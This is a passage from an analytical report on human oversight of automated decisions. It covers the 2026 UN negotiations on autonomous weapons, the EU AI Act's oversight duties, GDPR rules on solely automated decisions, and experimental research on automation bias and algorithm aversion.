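| Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | Limits that states should impose | In the draft on 1 September; fate in the adopted text unclear |
| Significant changes by the weapon to its mission parameters | Only with human intervention | Missing, according to France |
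| Restriction to military objects | Included | Gone since the July draft |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | States "shall" refrain, with narrow exceptions | Gone since 3 September |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard within the chain of command | Gone |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | Gone |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned in these terms | Added by July, then removed |

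The requirement of human involvement survived, but its wording changed. In Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the lawyer Bonnie Docherty urged states to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American and Turkish delegates later spoke of control and of human judgement, so states probably did not follow her advice. The wording matters because "control" on its own could include technical controls, such as software that keeps a weapon inside an area. A week after the adoption, Italy's delegate described the human element as something that people exercise directly or indirectly, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. That description leaves room for control from the outer loop.

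Docherty listed the four limits among the points worth keeping, so they were still in the draft when the last session began, but it is less clear whether they survived into the adopted report. In his summary of that report, the chair mentioned a specification of how people exercise control and judgement, along with relevant measures, but didn't name the limits. Panama's delegate regretted that the report lacked some practical guidance on applying judgement and control. If the group dropped the limits, attackers would still have to limit the effects of their weapons as IHL requires, but states would have lost an agreed list of ways to do it.

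The rule on mission parameters seems to have disappeared at the very end. On the last afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still explaining that it understood a paragraph on this subject to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to its mission parameters among the subjects that the report didn't cover. The American delegate also wanted more time to discuss when and how states should review modified systems. The omission is significant because a commander who sets limits from the outer loop needs to know that the weapon won't change them.

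The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript for 3 September, records the chair's explanation for deleting the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, he said, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He preferred to leave the matter to possible later negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Switzerland warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

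The group did describe the weapons concerned, which it had long failed to do. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever main function its designers intended. The air-defence battery would therefore presumably count as autonomous even on a night when an operator approves every shot, as long as it can fire without her. A weapon also counts if people give it a class of targets and it determines which members of the class to engage. The chair distinguished such a class from a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. An operator who sends a weapon to find any matching vehicle in a valley is therefore using an autonomous weapon, but she may not be if she sends it against a column she has already identified.

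### Russia and Türkiye

Russia's delegate said at the preparatory meeting that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He thought such weapons could even reduce the harm from fighting. He called human control important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it. Other states could then still object to an unlawful attack, but would have no common standard for objecting to weak control beforehand.

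Türkiye joined the consensus on several conditions. It isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, and it understood every "must" in the text as referring to obligations a state already has. It said that accepting those formulations didn't mean recognising them as settled customary law. In its reading, the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also declared that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

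The December draft didn't require constant control either, and treaty supporters had backed the draft's approach. They disagree with Türkiye mainly over whether states should turn the agreed limits into binding rules.

### The United States and Directive 3000.09

American delegates also hold that existing IHL is enough, but they define the human role differently from Russia. Their standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article West Point's Lieber Institute published in May 2026, treats the 2023 version as current, as does Sari, who consulted sources as late as August 2026.

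The United States deliberately leaves "appropriate" without a fixed meaning. For example, a defensive counter-drone system in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it searches for a target) in a city, according to the Lieber Institute's article. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The September wording, which apparently attaches "human" to "judgement" alone, looks like a compromise with this position.

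According to the article, American delegates repeatedly make three arguments. The first is that IHL already requires human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that fixed standards of control would put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. The third is that people remain accountable because commanders set the mission's parameters and operators step in when necessary. Only the first argument directly concerns what the law now requires. The second is a reason not to make new law, and the third assumes that commanders and operators have enough control to be fairly held accountable.

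The article itself criticizes the flexible standard because it can weaken in a long war. It cites reports from Gaza that officers had to approve large numbers of machine-generated targets and often did little more than rubber-stamp them. An army could call such brief checks "appropriate" to the circumstances, and the word alone wouldn't show that the army was wrong.

A government can also rewrite its own policy, unlike a treaty. This became important in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon resisted extra contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's technology. Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" relies on the law and the Pentagon's own policy to set the limits, and both specify little.

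### The ICRC and the supporters of a treaty

The ICRC considers the group's elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, but not for a finished treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, proposes two additions. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians, or to fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces or criminals would start using them.

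The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change in this way between activation and attack. The restriction would therefore reduce but not remove the problem of early verification, since a tank's crew can still surrender and civilians can be nearby.

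The ICRC describes these rules as additional to existing IHL, which effectively concedes that current law doesn't contain them in that form. It argues that a treaty is needed because general duties leave too much to each attacker's judgement. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, also want a ban on weapons that target people and binding rules on the rest.

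Governments that favour further work don't all want the same kind of rules. Switzerland supports a binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding and political commitments. France suggested a mandate to negotiate and offered to look for one that every state could accept. India wants any framework not to restrict legitimate research and development. China welcomed the report and called for a mutually acceptable mandate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* criticises China's approach for keeping a rhetorical commitment to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation.

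### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the end of the September session there were 70, a majority of the members, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 including states outside the convention. In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC, quoted by A News, counted 163 states behind that call. The committee decides by majority, so its vote showed broad support but couldn't force the CCW to act.

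The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which is held every five years. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026).

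They didn't get it, and the conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The expert group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to A News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a legally binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

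The United States and Russia opposed a binding commitment. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), reports, citing the Guardian, that Russia obstructed tougher limits and dragged out the talks. It adds that more than 100 states wanted a new treaty and that Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, was among those that supported or would accept a protocol.

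The new mandate requires the group to produce an instrument, not just exchange views. But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028. Treaty supporters could turn to a forum that decides by majority, but South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and a treaty concluded elsewhere would bind only the states that joined it. If the major military powers stayed out, their weapons would remain under the general rules.

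### What binds an attacker today

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to autonomous weapons, as do the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. These rules bind states whether or not the group's report restates them. States' exact obligations differ somewhat because not all have joined Additional Protocol I and they disagree about which of its rules are also customary law.

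The rest of the adopted text is not binding in itself. This includes the recommended measures for reducing risk and, where it goes beyond existing IHL, the statement on control and human judgement. Panama's delegate, who wanted stronger rules, acknowledged this and added that nobody may read the elements in a way that weakens existing obligations. Military lawyers may still cite the elements as evidence of what states believe IHL requires. Türkiye's statement for the record looks like an attempt to limit that use.

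Banning weapons that target people and limiting targets to military objectives by nature are proposals that don't even have the status of agreed elements. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy and binds only the Pentagon's own personnel.

An officer who activates an autonomous weapon today must therefore do everything feasible to verify its targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, but no rule expressly requires anyone to approve each target. These duties may still require approval in some circumstances. If an operator has a working video link and a minute to check, and could see on the screen that a vehicle is an ambulance, looking is feasible and the duty to verify probably requires it. An operator with half a second to stop an incoming shell may have no feasible check left, and whether the shot is lawful then depends mostly on what people did before they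 switched the weapon on.

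## What does civil law require of the people in control?

The law of war doesn't expressly require anyone to approve each target. European law on civilian uses covers the person in control in more detail. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists what the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Both laws place their duties on companies and public authorities rather than on the person in control.

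The AI Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which, according to The National Law Review, include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

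### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's online edition of *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, a credit-scoring program might hide its score until the clerk has entered her own view, or the provider might instruct the bank to have a second clerk recheck a sample of refusals.

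The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

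The law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so software that ranks job applicants may not need a stop button. The words "safe state" matter more for machines that move, since a car that stops in the fast lane is still dangerous.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The list of five abilities covers two of them, knowledge and causal power, fairly well. It addresses the third, self-control, only through automation bias, and it omits the fourth, the overseer's intentions, so a racist admissions officer could have all five abilities.

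Overseers are on the loop when they can disregard, override or stop a system that would otherwise carry on, and the knowledge on the list prepares them to do so. Baum and Laux therefore hold that Article 14 demands a different kind of involvement from the GDPR, which many lawyers read as requiring a person in the loop. They add that oversight in the legal sense requires a person who is in a position to correct the system and is also prepared and able to intervene effectively.

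Article 14 does put people in the loop in one case, which is remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Because the checks must be separate, a second officer can't just countersign the first one's finding.

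But the two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Another article partly makes up for this when police run such searches on recorded material. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output, and they generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority no later than 48 hours after the search.

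### What the deployer must add

That rule for the police comes from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties. Its main rule on oversight requires deployers to assign it to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority matters because an override button is of little use to a clerk who has to justify every override to a hostile manager.

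Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is in use.

Article 26 sets no minimum time per case or maximum workload, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time to think, and a court may one day agree. Until then, a bank can assign 400 applications a day to a well-trained clerk who has full authority to overrule the score.

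### When the duties start, and whom they leave out

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force a week earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

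Older systems may remain exempt for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that lawfully sold even one copy before that date can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but the European Union set no such deadline for private deployers. A bank could therefore use an unchanged scoring system well into the 2030s without coming under Article 14 or 26.

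The Omnibus also takes machinery, including AI-driven machinery, largely out of the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also softened a more general duty, so that providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but only have to take measures that support such knowledge.

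The Act's *Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems in so far as public bodies or private companies market or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The air-defence battery is therefore outside the Act. *Recital 24* in the preamble, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives as one reason that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. International law currently has no agreed standard for an operator's knowledge, training or authority, so it will specify the abilities needed to oversee guns in less detail than EU law does for overseeing credit scores.

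### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

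The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the article by adding a person who approves whatever the machine recommends. The leading judgment on the article, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a similar way of avoiding it, in which two companies divided the process.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing that person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of the data. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

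The Court found that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself. The second condition was undisputed, because SCHUFA computed the score automatically. On the third, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract.

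Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would have no duty to explain the score to the applicant because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. The German court had serious doubts about the most obvious candidate, a national law on scoring, because that law regulates the use of scores and not their calculation.

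Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for legal commentary, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. If banks often lent to people with low scores, the same score might only be advice. So whether a person's involvement counts here depends on what people do with the output over many cases, and a bank can't settle the matter by naming a human decision-maker in its procedures.

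The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, Parliament and Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes when the AI Omnibus took effect in late July 2026. At that point Article 22 had not changed since the Court decided the case.

### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain, supervision in South Korea

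The GDPR doesn't define how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. The UK introduced an explicit test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

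The Act doesn't say what makes involvement meaningful, but it lets the government specify by regulation which kinds do or don't count. Although the Act makes the test for human involvement clearer, it also reduces the consequences of failing it. For most personal data, British law no longer prohibits significant automated decisions in principle, but permits them if the organisation informs the person and allows them to make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health.

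South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's AI Act. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening, must have people manage and supervise it. They must also manage its risks and, as far as is technically feasible, be able to explain its results and the main criteria behind them. The Act itself does not specify what the supervisor must know or be able to do, and it has no equivalent of the British test for whether a person took part in a particular decision.

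### A loan refused in four seconds

Suppose a man applies online for a loan. A credit agency calculates his score, the bank's software marks it as too low, and a clerk sees the score and a recommendation to refuse. Four seconds later she clicks "confirm". She is in the loop because no refusal goes out without her click, however routine it has become.

Under the GDPR, a lawyer would examine the bank's general practice as well as this one click. If the bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, the agency makes the decision when it calculates the score, even if a clerk clicks afterwards. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions to the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, and the applicant can ask it for meaningful information about the logic involved.

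If the bank calculates the score itself, the SCHUFA judgment doesn't directly cover the case. The applicant would have to argue that the refusal is still "solely" automated because the clerk added nothing, which is a good argument given the Court's concern about circumvention. If he wins and the bank relies on the contract exception, he can ask for human intervention and contest the refusal. But Article 22 doesn't require the bank to assign someone other than the clerk, or to spend longer on the second review than she spent on the first.

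The AI Act sets duties for the provider and the bank, but no test of whether the clerk really decided. If the system comes under the new rules from December 2027, the provider must have enabled her to understand the score's limits, remain aware of her tendency to follow it, and disregard it. The bank must have chosen someone competent, trained her, and given her authority and support. It must also tell the applicant that it uses the system. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary published by Cambridge, adds that anyone who deploys a system to evaluate creditworthiness must first assess its impact on fundamental rights. If the bank and the provider have done all this, taking four seconds may be bad practice, but Articles 14 and 26 do not prohibit it.

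In Britain, the clerk's four-second involvement is probably not meaningful, because the refusal rests almost entirely on profiling and she looked at nothing else. If so, the refusal counts in law as solely automated. That doesn't make it unlawful, but the bank must inform the applicant and let him make his case, obtain human intervention and challenge the result. If the bank skipped these duties because it was counting on the clerk's involvement, it would be in breach of them.

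Giving the clerk more time wouldn't help much by itself. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their judgement independently of a machine from people who form it through the machine's own representations, and note that a person's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. If the clerk knows nothing about the applicant except his score, she has no grounds to disagree with it, however long she looks at it. To make a useful check, she would need his file, where she might find that a debt behind the low score was paid off a year ago, and the power to approve the loan.

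None of these rules imposes a duty on the clerk herself. They affect her work only indirectly, through the software she receives, the training and authority her employer gives her, and what happens if the applicant complains.

### Enabling oversight and achieving it

Article 14 can be criticised because a provider could comply with its wording even if no overseer ever corrected an error. It requires that people *can* oversee a system effectively and that overseers are *enabled* to do the five things on the list. The duty concerning automation bias shows the problem most clearly, because someone can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. Experiments are needed to find out how often people do.

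Chiodo and colleagues think that both Article 22 and Article 14 oversimplify the human in the loop by ignoring how much the available arrangements differ. The clerk who can only confirm or block a refusal does what they call trivial monitoring, but Article 14 doesn't distinguish her from a loan officer who works through the case with the software. They also warn that a person in the loop can end up taking the blame for a faulty system's errors, which protects the system instead of the public.

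Their list of ways in which human control fails helps show what the AI Act covers. The failures fall into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable workplace demands. Article 14 deals mainly with the interface, and the training that Article 26 requires should prevent some failures of the person. The Act is weakest on workflow, where failures such as too little time to react and unrealistic expectations depend on staffing decisions that Article 26 largely leaves to the deployer.

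Regulators have practical reasons to prefer duties about design, instructions and training. An inspector can check whether an override exists and works, how the instructions describe known errors, and whether the clerk attended her training, but not how carefully she considered a particular refusal. A duty to achieve the right result would also be hard to apply fairly, since even a careful clerk will sometimes turn down a person who would have repaid. And a provider can comply with a design duty before the system harms anyone.

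The EU has prepared for such inspections. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office powers to enter premises, examine records and question staff for the systems it supervises. Most bank scoring systems would fall to national authorities instead. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, already has guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. But inspectors also need criteria. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) finds that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. The technical standards that might help are late. Once they exist, a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply, so any weakness in the standards will carry over into what the law accepts as oversight.

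The practical argument is convincing for providers, who can't control how a bank runs its loan department. It is much weaker for the bank, which can measure how long its clerks take and how often they overrule the score. Courts can use such figures too, as in the SCHUFA case, which depended on how often a low score led to a refusal. But a high rate of agreement, such as clerks confirming 98 per cent of refusals, could mean either that they click without reading or that they check carefully and find the score is usually right.

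## Do people who approve each decision catch the machine's errors?

Researchers test how carefully people check a machine's advice by giving them a task, making some of the advice wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. In most of these experiments, people catch some errors and miss others, and they also reject a good deal of correct advice.

### Forty students with an unreliable helper

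Much of the later work on automation bias goes back to an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). The experiment compared people who flew a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the set-up. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Each student faced 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

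The aid did not flag six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. In six other cases the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, although they could have caught each error by checking the right gauge or the map.

These students guessed, on average, that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right about 94 per cent of the time. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The students followed the aid even though they knew it was fallible. This raises a difficulty for the EU's AI Act, which is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

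In the 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. The abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the events where the aid failed. An aid can therefore reduce the total number of errors even if it causes new ones.

Someone who only approves a machine's recommendations mainly risks accepting bad advice, but she can also miss what the machine leaves out. If targeting software overlooks an ambulance beside a target, it won't alert her to it, and she will notice the ambulance only if she has her own view of the scene and checks it.

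Skitka also tested whether a second person helps, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. About half of the participants missed at least one of the six events that the aid failed to announce. The average number missed was 1.85, regardless of whether people worked alone or in pairs. This suggests that rules adding a second reviewer may not catch more errors, although the EU's rule on biometric matches requires separate checks, whereas Skitka's pairs shared a task.

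### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the question in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten aircraft from a picture with parts hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from a "team member", described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

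People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. The estimated chance of switching to an algorithm's answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who got every practice round right later switched to the algorithm's answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

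These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often they erred, since changing an answer isn't an error when the advice is right. People also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, an advantage few reviewers have at work. A bank clerk or an officer approving a strike usually sees the recommendation first and, like the judge shown a risk score, tends to notice what fits it.

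Soldiers might do better than the public because of their training, or worse because they are used to acting fast on information from their equipment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analyzed the easier rounds, in which studying the picture carefully was enough to find the right answer, to see what people did when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs.

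| Share of these trials | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected the algorithm's right answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These percentages are shares of all such trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. In a statistical model that adjusts for age, skill and knowledge of AI, the chance of following wrong advice is about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets.

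The cadets' result is the best evidence so far that a military reviewer can resist bad advice, but the reason is unclear. The cadets were much better at the task in practice, getting 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training probably helped, but concede that they can't prove it. The test was a 12-minute survey with no lives at stake.

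The 44 per cent is the more surprising number. Psychologists call the rejection of good automated advice algorithm aversion, and the cadets were no less prone to it than the public, though some of them may just have been confident in their first answer. Either way, a reviewer who rarely changes her mind is safe from bad advice but gets little benefit from good advice. Rejecting good advice can be deadly when the advice is not to attack. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

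### A recommendation that discriminates

Wrong advice about whether an aircraft is friendly is a factual error. In civilian settings, a recommendation can be unlawful even if the prediction behind it is accurate, for example if it relies on an applicant's sex. A reviewer who checks only whether the prediction is likely to be accurate will miss this problem.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. One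 group decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality. The third had advice from an AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but did not follow either consistently. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

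But the AI's influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. Reviewers can evidently overrule a machine very often and still pass on its bias, because a slight influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

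Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. Sterz and colleagues would call this a lack of fitting intentions, which a better screen or more time wouldn't fix.

Other research suggests that people defer selectively. In 2023 the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, people followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person it concerned. Civil servants did not show this pattern in the last experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that they were wary after a recent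 scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits.

Reviewers who defer selectively, accepting the machine's advice when it matches their prejudices and rejecting it when it seems implausible, will miss the errors they share with the machine. This weakens the argument that human review adds protection because people and machines make different mistakes.

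### When review helps

Some reviewers catch the machine's errors in practice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a computed risk score for each family. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that a technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. The staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the risk themselves.

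Even experts can miss a machine's errors when the evidence is in front of them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. All of them could see the whole image. Skitka's students could also see their gauges, but they were busy operating a joystick.

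Practice doesn't reliably teach people to reject a machine's bad advice. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, acknowledges that child-welfare experts have corrected wrong advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023) concludes that organisations should use human monitors only where evidence from that particular use shows that they prevent harm.

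The widest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which statisticians regard as small. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions and showed more promise when people created something, such as a text. On average, combinations did better than people alone.

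The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In another, on telling bird species apart, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. People who know the subject better than the machine can apparently also tell when to trust it. When they know it less well, giving them the final decision makes the result worse than the machine's alone, as Clark (2024) points out in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

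This weakens the case for keeping a person in the loop as machines improve. Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems in them were weaker than today's, and people will now be the better judge in fewer tasks. But average accuracy isn't quite the right measure of a legal safeguard. A reviewer who rejects several good recommendations but stops the bombing of one school bus lowers the average and may still be worth having. Judging that requires separate counts of the good recommendations rejected and the bad ones approved.

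### One thousand recommendations

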